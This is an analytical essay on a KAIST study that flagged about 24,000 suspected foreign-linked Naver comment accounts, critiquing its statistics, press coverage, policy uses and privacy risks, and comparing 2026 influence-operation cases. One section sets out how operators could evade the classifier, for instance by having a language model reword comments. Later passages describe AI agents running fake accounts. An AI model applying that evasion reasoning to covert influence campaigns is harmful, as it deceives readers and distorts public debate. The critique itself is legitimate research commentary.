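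The team calculated the suspected share for each week and then averaged the weeks, so quiet weeks count as much as busy ones. Dividing the average numbers in the first two rows gives lower shares, 0.58% and 0.70%, and a larger relative increase of 22%. By either method, elections added about one suspected account per thousand newcomers.

South Korea held 14 such elections during the period. At six extra accounts a week, they would have added about 750 accounts to the list, or 3% of the total. A single election may have contributed much of this. The largest spike came around the presidential election of May 2017, when 635 suspected accounts appeared in a month, more than four times the average for election periods. That vote followed the removal of President Park Geun-hye and probably drew an unusual number of angry people into the comments.

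The remaining difference is statistically significant, but it could have arisen without an organised operation. The account classifier selected people who condemn South Korea and its leaders, and people with strong political opinions are more likely than baseball fans to start commenting during an election. An account's first comment in the pool may also come years after its first comment on Naver, so someone who had long commented on sport would count as new when they first commented on one of the selected political articles.

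### How readers voted

Kim and colleagues next examined which troll comments readers preferred. They measured visibility by the like ratio, the share of a comment's votes that are likes. The average was 0.514 for comments condemning South Korea, 0.422 for those condemning rivals, 0.362 for those praising the neighbouring state and 0.241 for those praising its partners. All the differences were statistically significant. Comments condemning South Korea had the highest ratio under four of the five presidents, but under Lee Myung-bak those condemning rivals had a higher one.

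Korean readers evidently liked praise of the neighbouring state less than criticism of their own country. That is believable, and would be useful to anyone running such accounts. It is less clear whether the criticism was popular compared with other Naver comments, because the team gives no like ratios for ordinary accounts.

Another study suggests that 0.514 may be rather low. *Network analysis reveals news press landscape and asymmetric user polarization* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) covers 36.9 million Naver comments on articles about candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The average comment had 5.95 likes and 1.34 dislikes, so about 82% of all votes were likes. This isn't directly comparable with KAIST's average, because adding up all the votes gives more weight to comments with many votes. KAIST also assigns a ratio of zero to comments without votes, which lowers its average.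 But the account classifier is consistent with a low ratio, since it uses a low average number of likes as a sign that an account is suspect.

Comments with a ratio of zero also affect the comparison between kinds of comment. About 30% of the troll comments had this ratio, and the published results do not separate those that readers disliked from those that nobody voted on. If readers ignored most praise of Russia, its average would be low even though few people objected to it.

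In the busiest year, the like ratio is also a poor guide to where a comment appeared. Naver changed its default comment order to newest first in May 2018. *Does rule change cause activity change?* compared comments from before and after the switch and found no effect on the number of comments but a significant fall in likes and dislikes. The votes were also spread more evenly afterwards. With fewer votes, more comments would have had none and so received a ratio of zero.

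### What the regression coefficient means

The team also tested whether stronger rhetoric was associated with a higher like ratio. It used a fractional logit model, a form of regression for outcomes between 0 and 1, and included terms for the year and month. The main explanatory variables were four "intensity" scores, one for each kind of condemnation or praise. Each score is the comment classifier's probability for that label. This is an imperfect measure of how strongly worded a comment is, because a calm accusation against the president could score as highly as a furious one.

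The coefficient for condemning South Korea was 0.1086. In this model, a coefficient changes the odds, which here means likes divided by dislikes. Raising the intensity from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e^0.1086, or about 1.115. A comment that starts with an even split has odds of 1, and they become 1.115. Converted back into a like ratio, that is

1.115 ÷ (1 + 1.115) ≈ 0.53

Out of 100 votes, the comment would get about 53 likes instead of 50. The same calculation for the other labels gives much larger changes:

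| Label | Coefficient | Like ratio at full intensity, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning South Korea | 0.1086 | 0.53 |
| Condemning rivals | −0.5093 | 0.38 |
| Praising the neighbouring state | −1.0888 | 0.25 |
| Praising partners | −0.2072 (not significant) | 0.45 |

The model predicts a like ratio of 0.5 when the intensity of condemning South Korea is 0.45. With the coefficient above, this implies a ratio of about 0.49 at zero intensity and 0.515 at full intensity. Kim and colleagues write that condemnation "significantly boosted engagement". The effect is statistically significant, but with more than four million comments, even a difference of under three percentage points easily reaches significance.

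The model's estimates for rhetoric may also include effects of the article's subject, because the model controls for the year and month but not for the article or publisher. A comment attacking a president will do well under an article whose readers already dislike that president and badly elsewhere, however strongly it is worded. Comparing comments under the same article would deal with most of this problem.

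### Would evading detection cost an operator readers?

Kim and colleagues use the regression to argue that operators would lose reach by evading their system. To avoid detection, an operator would have to tone down the rhetoric that the comment classifier detects, and that rhetoric is associated with more likes. They write cautiously that evasion "may come at the expense of reduced reach and influence".

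The regression suggests that even an operator who had to give up condemnation entirely would lose only about three likes in every hundred votes. The regression compares troll comments only with one another, so it can't show how well an operator would do with something else, such as a joke or a sympathetic comment about house prices.

Under the team's rule, a comment condemning South Korea counts as a troll comment only if the commenter also seems foreign. An operator with a Korean internet connection and an ordinary Korean username could therefore condemn the country just as harshly and still have a good chance of avoiding the label.

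Condemnation is also not among the five measurements that contributed most to the account classifier's decisions. Operators could easily change several of the five, for example by unfollowing the 70 known accounts or using a language model to reword repeated comments. Dropping the praise would help them, because readers respond worse to praise than to any other rhetoric. By the model's estimates, removing strong praise from a comment with a like ratio of 0.25 would raise the ratio to 0.50. The extra likes would also make the classifier less likely to flag the account.

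The regression therefore supports the opposite of the team's conclusion, at least for praise. An operator who read the paper could use its findings to become both harder to detect and more popular.

### Attacks on politicians from both camps

To see whom the accounts attacked, the team counted the words that the comment classifier had marked as targets in comments that condemned South Korea and had a like ratio of exactly 1. Seven of the ten most frequent targets were political leaders. Moon Jae-in, the liberal president from 2017 to 2022, had 16,651 mentions. Lee Jae-myung, a liberal presidential candidate during the period, had 13,522, and the conservative president Yoon Suk-yeol had 9,887. Cho Kuk, another liberal politician, had 6,314.

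KAIST describes these as the targets that "drew the highest public engagement", but any comment with at least one like and no dislikes has a ratio of 1. That includes a comment with a single like and excludes one with 5,000 likes and ten dislikes. About 21% of all troll comments, or some 880,000, had a ratio of 1. Widely read political comments almost always get at least one dislike, so this selection probably leaves out most of them.

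The researchers take the attacks on both camps as a sign that the accounts were stirring up conflict instead of promoting one side, and cite earlier research finding that trolls tend to amplify polarisation. Kim and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract, where they describe the attacks as "potentially amplifying polarization", than in the conclusion, where they write that the pattern "demonstrates" that the operations put polarisation ahead of any party's interests. KAIST makes the strongest claim in its announcement, describing the accounts' main target as "the maximization of division and confrontation within Korean society".

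Koreans angry at their own politicians would produce the same pattern. If half the accounts belonged to conservatives who attacked only Moon and the other half to liberals who attacked only Yoon, the combined list of targets would include both men, even though no account had attacked both sides. Lee and colleagues found two such groups on Naver when they classified 21,461 active commenters by the political leaning of the news outlets whose articles they commented on. Most were close to one extreme or the other. Some could have been foreign accounts, but the division appears across the whole group.

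The three liberals named above have 36,487 mentions together, nearly four times as many as Yoon. Lee and colleagues' study may explain why, since about 68% of its active commenters leaned conservative. If the people who vote on comments lean the same way, attacks on liberals will be more likely to escape dislikes and enter the selection, whatever the writers intended. The totals for individual politicians are also uncertain because the team counted different spellings separately. For example, Moon and Yoon also appear under the Chinese characters for their surnames.

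The results for each presidency follow domestic news closely. Under Park Geun-hye, the ten most frequent targets included Park, her confidante Choi Soon-sil, the Sewol ferry, which sank in 2014, and "Hell Joseon", a bitter Korean nickname for South Korea. Under Moon, they included "Mun Jae-ang", a pun that turns his name into the word for disaster. Korean critics of these governments used such language every day, although foreign operators could also copy it.

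The incumbent president was among the ten most frequent targets in all five periods. South Korea had two liberal and three conservative presidents in those years, so anyone who consistently attacked the government would have attacked both camps. Either a Chinese nationalist with a grudge against the South Korean government or a Korean who despises whoever is in power might do this.

Counting whom ordinary accounts attacked in the same way would help separate these explanations. The ordinary accounts would need to have commented on the same articles and to be about as active as the suspected ones, because the most active users are also the most hostile. In Kim and Noh's sample, 60% of comments by the most active 1% of users were uncivil or hateful, compared with 39% for the least active 40%. If the ordinary accounts attacked the same politicians in similar proportions, the list of targets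 would not be evidence of a foreign strategy. Kim and colleagues report how often ordinary accounts condemned South Korea, but not whom they condemned.

The KAIST researchers also don't report whether individual suspected accounts attacked both camps. An operation could have some accounts pose as conservatives and others as liberals, so one-sided accounts would not rule it out. But a large number of accounts that attacked Moon and Yoon equally would be much harder to explain as ordinary partisanship. Such accounts should be easy to spot, because most active commenters on the site keep firmly to one side.

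## The response from August to December 2026

Some of the caution in the KAIST paper disappeared within a day of the announcement. Kim and colleagues call the accounts "suspected" and "model-detected", and write of influence campaigns "from potentially the major neighboring state". They are less guarded in the title, which includes the phrase "Information Attacks", and in the conclusion, where they warn that readers cannot easily tell which comments "are part of a coordinated foreign influence campaign". That wording presupposes that the campaign exists.

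KAIST went further in its press release, crediting the team with a technology that can "precisely detect" traces of hidden influence operations and with "data-based evidence" for activity that people had discussed mostly as a suspicion. Alice Oh, one of the senior researchers, said in the release that the AI had precisely identified "organized behavioral signals intended to provoke conflict", but the model cannot observe intentions.

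KAIST also misdescribed how the team chose which accounts to search. According to the release, the researchers tracked accounts that had links to the known ones or were "repeatedly commenting on the same news articles". In the paper, the search included every account that had left at least one comment under any of the 262,875 articles. A reader of the release would think that four million accounts had repeatedly commented on the same articles as the known ones, but many had left only one comment.

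### The headlines

On 12 August a headline in the business newspaper E-Daily said that KAIST had confirmed "foreign-originated opinion manipulation" in news comments. The Korean word for "confirmed", *hwagin*, can mean either confirming a claim or establishing that something is there. E-Daily's summary used the same word to say that the researchers had "confirmed" some 24,000 accounts suspected of foreign-linked activity. The summary is fair, because the team did find accounts that it suspects, but the headline presents the suspicion as a finding.

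Other news outlets also left the uncertainty out of their headlines. Kim Young-jun's Electronic Times report (2026), *2만여 개 네이버 계정, 韓 정치 갈등 조장*, states in its headline that some 20,000 Naver accounts stoked political conflict in South Korea, though the text calls them suspected. It also repeats KAIST's mistake about repeated commenting. Kim Yong-seok's report for the news agency Newspim (2026), *사회갈등 부추긴 댓글, 외국 연계계정 2만 4000개 찾았다*, announced that 24,000 "foreign-linked accounts" had been found. Seoul Shinmun's *댓글 부대 잡는 '저승사자' AI 나왔다* (2026) hailed a "grim reaper" AI that catches comment armies, and used "suspected" only in the summary.

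Nam did the reverse in The Korea Times, using "suspected" in the headline but referring to "foreign-linked accounts" without that qualifier in the first sentence. ZDNet Korea was the most restrained. Its headline was about a technology for analysing "troll behaviour", which it defined as posting inflammatory or unpleasant material online. This is the everyday meaning rather than the paper's, but it contains no accusation against a foreign state.

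The next morning Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the conservative People Power Party, cited the study at the National Assembly and promised to push hard for labels showing commenters' nationality. The headline of Song (2026), *장동혁 "네이버 댓글 1.1억개 중 악성계정 2.4만개...댓글 국적표시제 도입 추진"*, quoted him as saying there were 24,000 "malicious accounts" among 110 million comments. This wording confuses accounts with comments and replaces "suspected" with "malicious".

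### The unnamed country

Kim and colleagues explain in a short note that they anonymised the suspected country of origin to focus on "technical patterns rather than geopolitical conflict". They also anonymised it in the comments they translated, so one commenter appears to recommend "MNS-style socialism" to Koreans.

Few readers will doubt that the suspected country is China. The paper lists Russia as the country's partner and the United States and Japan as its rivals, which leaves only China and North Korea among South Korea's neighbours. The other details rule out North Korea. The country retaliated economically over the THAAD missile system. According to the commenters, it has 56 ethnic groups, bought American bonds in the 2008 financial crisis and will have the world's largest economy within ten years. The reference list includes the US Army report on how China fights and a study of China's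 cognitive warfare against Taiwan.

Not naming the country still has some value, because it makes it harder for anyone to quote KAIST as having accused China. But a paper that named China would have had to explain why it attributed the accounts to the Chinese state and not to Chinese people, and a label such as "foreign state-suspected" makes that question easy to overlook. Keeping the country unnamed may also be why the team did not publish its list of foreign words, which would have identified the country immediately.

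### Where the list and the data went

By the time the preprint came out in June, the team had given Naver and INSS its full list of 24,068 accounts for "immediate verification and mitigation". The list includes the 23,998 suspected accounts and the 70 known ones.

Naver was an obvious recipient of the list because it holds the login records. INSS is a more uncomfortable choice because it chose the original 70 accounts, which gives it an interest in the outcome, and because it belongs to an intelligence service that the law forbids to interfere in domestic politics. Most of the comments that made the listed accounts look suspicious condemn South Korea, often by attacking its politicians. An arm of the intelligence service therefore has a list of people who do this, and nobody has measured how many of them have any foreign link. Kim and colleagues describe no limits on what the recipients may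 do with the list or how long they may keep it. INSS would presumably still need help from Naver or another source to identify the account holders.

The public version is on Zenodo, an open archive for research data. It contains the 112 million comments with usernames partly masked, and the team keeps the full usernames on restricted servers to handle removal requests. An owner can have an account removed by sending evidence such as a screenshot of the Naver profile, and a person can have a single comment removed by giving its web address. A guide in Korean and English explains how people can find their own comments using the text and the visible first letters of the username.

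Other people could find commenters in the data the same way. A colleague who remembers an argument, or a stranger who sees the same comment on Naver, could match it to the data and then open the commenter's public history. The team writes that it shares the suspected accounts as well as the comments, so a match might expose someone as a suspected foreign troll. Masking does not prevent such matches, but it slows them down, which gives some protection when there are 24,000 accounts.

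Removal also covers only the team's own dataset and future releases. It does not affect copies that other people have downloaded, and the paper does not extend it to the lists at Naver and INSS. The paper describes no procedure for someone who wants the label reviewed instead of the data deleted, which is an odd omission in a project whose main selling point is that it gives people reasons they can contest.

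### Naver's answer in the National Assembly

On 7 October the Assembly's culture committee questioned Kim Kwang-hyun, Naver's chief data and content officer, during its audit of the culture ministry. Jeong Yu-rim (2026) reported the exchange in *최민희 "댓글 없애면 안 되나"⋯네이버 "긍정 기능도, 우려 공감"*. Choi Min-hee of the ruling Democratic Party presented the KAIST study and said that comments were no longer the public forum they had once been, and that the problems were worst at elections. Choi described Naver as the most influential portal and structurally vulnerable to attack, and asked whether it couldn't simply abolish comments.

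Kim replied that he shared the concern but that comments also had a positive role in letting users exchange opinions. He promised to look for good solutions. In Jeong's report of the exchange, neither of them mentioned the list of accounts, which Naver had had since at least June. Naver doesn't appear to have announced any action against those accounts or disclosed what its records show about them.

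He was more specific about film reviews. Choi asked whether Naver's measures against macros had worked, and he said the company had found and dealt with some errors after a recent redesign. Naver had deleted duplicate reviews and corrected likes and dislikes that its system had counted twice. The company had also detected abnormal traffic for some films, including *암살자(들)* ("Assassin(s)"), and asked the police to investigate. It was temporarily showing that film's reviews newest first.

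In the film case, Naver found the abuse in traffic data that no outside researcher could have collected. Naver could examine the 24,068 accounts in the same way. People who type their comments by hand leave no machine-like traffic, so finding none would not clear every account, but the data might still show shared devices or disguised connections.

Politicians from both main parties had now used the study to argue for different remedies. The finding that the accounts attacked both camps probably helped, because either party could present itself as a victim. Kim and Hong's 2024 study was less convenient for liberals because, according to the column carried by Daum, its suspected accounts mostly criticised conservative politicians.

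### Labelling commenters by country

Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker in Jang's party, had already proposed compulsory nationality labels by October 2024. That month, Kim Jung-ha, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, wrote in a column that the idea was controversial but worth considering. The proposal had evidently not become law by August 2026, as Jang was still promising to introduce it. It is unclear whether a bill is now before the Assembly.

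Labels would let readers see where a comment came from and decide for themselves how much weight to give it, without stopping anyone from commenting. Neither Naver nor the government would have to judge whether an opinion was acceptable. Labels would also expose operators who were careless about hiding their location. A location label might be quick to build, since the metadata that the KAIST team collected from Naver already included a region for each commenter.

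But location and nationality are different things, and they differ most for the people whom a label is most likely to harm:

| Commenter | Location label | Nationality label |
|---|---|---|
| Korean engineer working in Shenyang | China | South Korea |
| Ethnic Korean from China living in Seoul | South Korea | China |
| Chinese nationalist writing openly from Shenyang | China | China |
| Paid agent in Shenyang with a Korean proxy and a borrowed Korean account | South Korea | South Korea |
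| Korean contractor in Seoul working for a foreign client | South Korea | South Korea |

Either kind of label would mark both members of an influence operation in the table, the agent and the contractor, as South Korean. Labels could therefore help a competent operation by making its comments look authentically South Korean. On Naver's figures for 13 April 2020, a location label would have marked about one comment in 240 as Chinese and a larger share as American. Nearly all the rest would have been marked as South Korean, including any posted through a Korean proxy.

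### Closing the comments

Under Choi's suggestion there would be no comments, so nobody would have to decide which commenters are foreign, and nobody would be falsely accused. Naver moved in this direction before the June 2026 local elections by removing comments from beneath political articles. The loss to public debate may also be smaller than it sounds, because the most active tenth of commenters write about half of all comments.

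Still, almost everyone affected would be someone not suspected in the study. Ordinary accounts outnumber suspected ones by about 168 to 1 and wrote 87% of the comments in the pool. An operation shut out of Naver could also move to another platform. Kim and Hong found three times as many suspected accounts on YouTube as on Naver in 2024.

### Extra review during elections

KAIST recommends a narrower measure. Portals would use the system during elections and national crises to watch for suspicious new accounts in real time, and would prioritize reviewing coordinated attacks on politicians. Experts would make the decisions, using the marked words as an aid. Kim and colleagues add that when a suspicious message is false, reviewers could publish a correction instead of deleting it.

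The workload looks manageable because an average of 34 suspected accounts first appeared in each election week, and one reviewer could check that many in a week by spending an hour on each. With Naver's login records, an hour might be enough to clear a student or an emigrant whom the model had flagged because of a region marker.

The promised real-time detection is difficult. The team counted those 34 accounts in hindsight, from records that in some cases covered years. On the day an account first appears, the model may have only one comment to analyze, which makes its measurements of repetition and duration almost meaningless. Its training examples probably included no accounts with so few comments, so it has had little or no training on the new accounts that KAIST wants it to catch.

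The choice of reviewer also matters, because the system would send harsh criticism of politicians for review in the weeks when voters most need to be free to make it. Naver's own staff would be less alarming reviewers than INSS, given what the intelligence service did before the 2012 election.

Jang has raised a similar fear about an amended network law against false and manipulated information, which took effect on 7 July. E-Daily reported that Naver and Daum had updated their rules to include procedures for reporting such material. On 6 July, Jang wore a black mask to a party meeting to protest against what he called a gag law. Seoul Shinmun's *검은 마스크 쓴 장동혁 “7일부터 입틀막법…李대통령 반대 댓글 사라질 것”* (2026) reported his warning that the government could use "fake news" labels and fines of up to 1 billion won to silence people, and that comments opposing President Lee Jae-myung would disappear. Five weeks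 later, Jang embraced the KAIST study, whose model treats condemnation of a president as a warning sign if the comment's author also seems foreign.

### When the accusation is the disinformation

False claims of Chinese interference have done serious damage in South Korea. President Yoon Suk-yeol used one to help justify martial law in December 2024. The following month, the US military command in the country denied a newspaper story that American and Korean troops had arrested 99 Chinese spies at an election training centre. The KAIST study did not examine ballots or vote counting, but people could easily use its figure of 24,000 suspected foreign accounts, whose numbers rise at elections, to support similar claims, especially when headlines leave out "suspected".

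Korean-Chinese residents and Koreans abroad would suffer much of the harm from wrong flags, because they are the most likely to be labelled as foreign in origin. Many of them have a legitimate part in South Korean politics, since citizens abroad can vote in presidential and parliamentary elections, and foreigners who have held permanent residence for at least three years can vote in local ones. A woman from Yanbian who has lived in Seoul for ten years might criticise the mayor on Naver as a voter, and other readers might dismiss her as a Chinese agent. A citizen could ignore the accusation more easily than someone whose employer or landlord already distrusts Chinese people. Some people in her position would probably stop commenting, and since nobody would record their silence as an error, the system would look more accurate than it was.

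Kim and colleagues recognise the danger to people the model wrongly flags, but do not discuss how the results might affect Chinese residents as a group, including those who have never written a comment.

### The case against waiting

A case in Kim Jung-ha's column suggests that caution also carries risks. In 2023 Yoon Min-woo's team at Gachon University identified an account with the nickname "Cheng Yang" as the leader of its suspected group. After the team published its findings, the user changed the nickname to "123456789". The following year Kim and Hong's team, studying comments about industry, identified "123456789" as the commander of the accounts it had found. If both teams were right, the user kept organising a foreign operation on the same website after researchers had publicly exposed it.

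They may have been wrong. A private individual might also change a nickname after unwelcome publicity and keep commenting, and the central accounts in a network don't necessarily direct the others. But Naver could have investigated either way. Kim and Hong's team wanted the government to go further and build a database of Chinese operatives, with profiles of their accounts. The KAIST list could easily become the start of that database, which is another reason to remove the innocent people from it first.

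Real operations, such as the one behind the Fukushima posts, also continue even after a president has made false claims about them. If people dismiss every new report as anti-Chinese propaganda, those behind the next campaign will benefit. Waiting for outside researchers to prove who runs an account will not help either, because only Naver can see the connection records.

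## Who runs such accounts and whether they change opinion: evidence from other 2026 cases

The KAIST team worked with public comments, so it could not tell who was paying a commenter or whether any reader changed their mind. Several other investigations published in 2026 had better evidence on one of these points. They covered other websites and countries, but they suggest what private records and experiments could add to the Naver case.

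### Accounts that seem to act together

The project most like KAIST's was *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026), a joint investigation by European public broadcasters. The journalists searched at least 17.5 million comments for coordinated inauthentic activity, in which accounts work together while hiding who is behind them. The comments appeared between April 2025 and March 2026 on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine news services, including Germany's Tagesschau, France 24 and Swissinfo. The journalists found political campaigns, commercial spam and hate speech posted by bots. Iran attracted more coordinated activity than any other topic.

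Searching for coordination has an advantage over KAIST's approach because it doesn't depend on guessing a commenter's nationality. But the topic of coordinated comments is weak evidence of who organised them. Iran's government, its opponents in exile and its foreign enemies all have reasons to organise comments about Iran. The broadcasters can read everything people post under their articles, but Meta, which owns both platforms, holds the login records. Without those records, an investigator may be able to show that accounts act together but cannot trace them to an office or a government.

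Similarity to a known operation is weak evidence too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an X account that posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Fake accounts from an earlier operation of Chinese origin had shared the same images. OpenAI considered the match grounds for more suspicion, but not enough to establish a connection between the two operations. By that standard, the 930 suspected Naver accounts that share a comment with a known account are worth investigating, but the shared comment is not enough to connect them to an operation. The rest of KAIST's list is based on looser similarities.

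### What a platform can see

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". According to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026), X said that 200 of them (one in a thousand) had posted about American policy on AI and energy, including electricity prices and data centres' strain on the grid. As with KAIST's 110 million comments, the number most likely to make headlines was far larger than the amount of activity that worried people.

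DiResta used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that published more than 70 studies of them between 2019 and 2024. She explains that platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among accounts. This information could make a company confident that someone was operating a network from China, but it did not always establish who that person was or whether the Chinese government had given the orders.

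Twitter, as X was then called, often released the posts from networks it had removed. Outside researchers could then look for the same people on other websites, and DiResta writes that what they found sometimes supported the company's description and sometimes didn't. X has given only a total and a list of topics for the 200,000 accounts, so researchers would need the account names or the posts to check its claims. In the Naver case, by contrast, the researchers have published the comments, but Naver has apparently not disclosed what its login records show.

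### Operators' own words

In October 2026, OpenAI reported on two influence operations whose members had used ChatGPT. The company had a different kind of evidence because it could read what the operators had typed, including drafts they had not yet published. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" and has a separate section on its mass commenting.

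Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Iranian group used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen publications. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), these comments presented Iran as the target of American aggression and Israel as an unreliable ally. OpenAI found that the group's social media activity received relatively few likes, views or replies.

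This is much stronger evidence of an operation than KAIST has for any of its suspected accounts. The same users wrote the comments, invented the journalists and drafted internal reports, so an innocent explanation is unlikely. Even with this evidence, OpenAI could not identify the people or organisation responsible. The accounts had connected through VPNs, and OpenAI judged that they were probably in Iran, partly because their users mostly wrote in Persian.

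The Russian case revealed more because the operators had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these updates shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI found signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, which reportedly took over from the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. The group had also set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing that Russians were in charge.

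A similar arrangement on Naver would be hard to detect from the comments alone. A Korean student with a part-time job "promoting friendship" with a neighbouring country would be Korean and hold sincere opinions. The comments would still be part of a foreign influence operation, even if the student denied it in good faith.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports on their own operation. In another case, a user described a campaign with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of its tactics. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

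Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the AI companies hold the conversations. The companies see only operators who use their products. The campaign with hundreds of staff also ran models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers, where no AI company could see or report the conversations.

### Instructions left in published text

Operators sometimes publish their instructions to language models by mistake. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The French government agency VIGINUM and the security company Recorded Future's Insikt Group had already attributed the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. Icard and colleagues used a language model to look for traces of the prompts behind the articles and found some on 50 of the 84 sites.

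The most revealing trace was a ten-point checklist at the end of an article, generated by the same model as the article, showing how well the text followed the model's instructions. These included removing references to other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents and writing positively about Putin. Such written instructions are harder to dispute as evidence of intent than a hostile article alone.

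The researchers flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. The evidence in 42 of these was less convincing because it was stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe to new posts, which might have come from the website's software. The researchers did not compare the model's decisions with human judgements, and they treat the counts as approximate.

Icard and colleagues relied on the two earlier investigations to identify who ordered the articles, because the checklist shows only what was ordered. They also had trouble establishing which model had written the articles. Insikt Group suspected three versions of Meta's Llama 3, so the researchers asked seven models to rewrite both the campaign's articles and genuine newspaper articles, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing. All three Llama versions changed the campaign's articles less, but so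 did two models that nobody had suspected. The difference was largest for one of those two, Mistral.

Searching the Naver comments for leftover instructions would take little effort, but it could only help with the last few years of the data, because language models of this kind were not available to the public in 2018, when the suspected accounts were most active. Comments are also short enough for a person to notice a stray instruction before posting.

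### What Naver's records could prove

Naver holds three kinds of record that would be more useful than the comments:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Login addresses | Several accounts repeatedly using the same connections, or hiding behind the same proxies | Who was typing, and for whom |
| Devices | One phone or computer operating accounts registered to different people | Whether the people were colleagues, relatives or paid staff |
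| Verified identities | The registered owner, whom investigators could question | Whether the owner wrote the comments, or had lent or sold the account |

A shared login address is the weakest of these clues, because everyone in a dormitory or office may use the same connection. Shared devices are better evidence. If 30 accounts belonging to unrelated people all ran on the same four phones for months, that would strongly suggest somebody was controlling them centrally. Dates would help to identify accounts that had changed owners. If a man in Daegu used an account on one phone for six years, and it then moved overnight to a device running 20 others, the account was probably sold.

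Naver would need to run the same checks on ordinary accounts that comment about as often as the suspected ones, because some device sharing is innocent. Couples share tablets, and retired parents borrow their children's computers. If 4% of the suspected accounts shared a device with another account on the list, that would be little cause for alarm if the figure for equally active ordinary accounts were 3.8%.

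None of these records would establish that a foreign government was paying. To prove that, investigators would need evidence of payments or orders, or a witness, as they did in the case against South Korea's own intelligence service. But they could use the records to clear many people with little effort. An account that one verified person has used on one phone in Incheon since 2012 is unlikely to belong to a foreign troll farm, though the records could not rule out that its owner is a paid contractor. Some of the older login records may no longer exist, which would make activity from 2018 particularly hard to investigate.

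### Accounts run by AI agents

KAIST's data end in March 2025, and operators have since acquired better tools. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake social media accounts. These programs use a language model to carry out a task without waiting for instructions at each step. American officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026). The officials and outside experts traced the activity to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

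One of the firms, IntelEye, had about 1,000 working accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. The company denied running an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse AI models, and that the agents' comments had not attracted much engagement.

IntelEye is Israeli and so was the election, but the model was DeepSeek, which is Chinese. An investigator who identified the model from the accounts' text and stopped there might have blamed China. The case also gives some support to the KAIST team's interpretation of the attacks on both political camps, since one operator did post on both sides. However, ordinary partisans could still explain the pattern on Naver.

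The account classifier relied most on whether an account followed known accounts and whether it repeated its own comments. Agents weaken both signals, because a program can coordinate 1,000 accounts without having them follow one another, and a language model can write a new comment each time. The model can also write good Korean, so foreign words and clumsy grammar would disappear. The comment classifier would then have to depend on usernames and writing regions, as it apparently did in the paraphrasing test.

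Better machine-generated Korean could also make it more harmful to treat language errors as a sign of foreign influence. If operators stop making these errors, a larger share of the people who still make them will be real immigrants writing for themselves. A classifier that still treated awkward Korean as suspicious would become worse at finding operations and would keep flagging the immigrants.

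Unlike many social networks, Naver requires commenters to verify their identity, so agents cannot easily create 1,000 verified accounts. Their operator would have to obtain existing accounts, as IntelEye did when it bought 10,000, and Naver might notice when the accounts changed hands. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told The New York Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". This is mainly a problem for people who can see only the comments. Device and traffic records would still contain useful evidence, although operators can try to disguise those too.

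### Changing what people talk about

Even a correctly identified operation may have no effect. DiResta's former group constantly emphasised that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". In 2022, Twitter released the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. It had connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of the 705,864 posts, or 84%, received no likes.

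The suspected Naver accounts did better than that, since about 70% of their troll comments got at least one like. Their operators may have been skilled, or many may have been ordinary Koreans whose views other readers shared. Either way, likes are a poor measure of persuasion, because people mostly like comments they already agree with.

Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina found a better way to measure one kind of impact. *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, examines 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. According to the stories, he or his wife had bought luxuries such as a yacht, a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Storm-1516 published each story online and used social media influencers to pass it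 on to people likely to believe and repeat it.

Two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, explained the method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the Russian story appeared. The team could therefore count all posts on X that mentioned Zelensky and calculate how many also contained the story's keyword:

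story's share = posts with both words ÷ all posts about Zelensky

The share was close to zero in the weeks before a story came out. In the week afterwards it averaged about 8%, which Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate.

The jump is good evidence that the operation caused the conversation, because there was no real shopping trip to discuss. It does not show that people believed the story, since posts mocking it and corrections by fact-checkers contain the same keywords as posts spreading it. The 8% may also be higher than the operation usually achieves, because the team chose well-documented stories, and a story that nobody noticed is less likely to be documented. Warren and Linvill do not claim to have measured belief. They argue that changing the subject can be enough, particularly if politicians mistake the conversation for public opinion.

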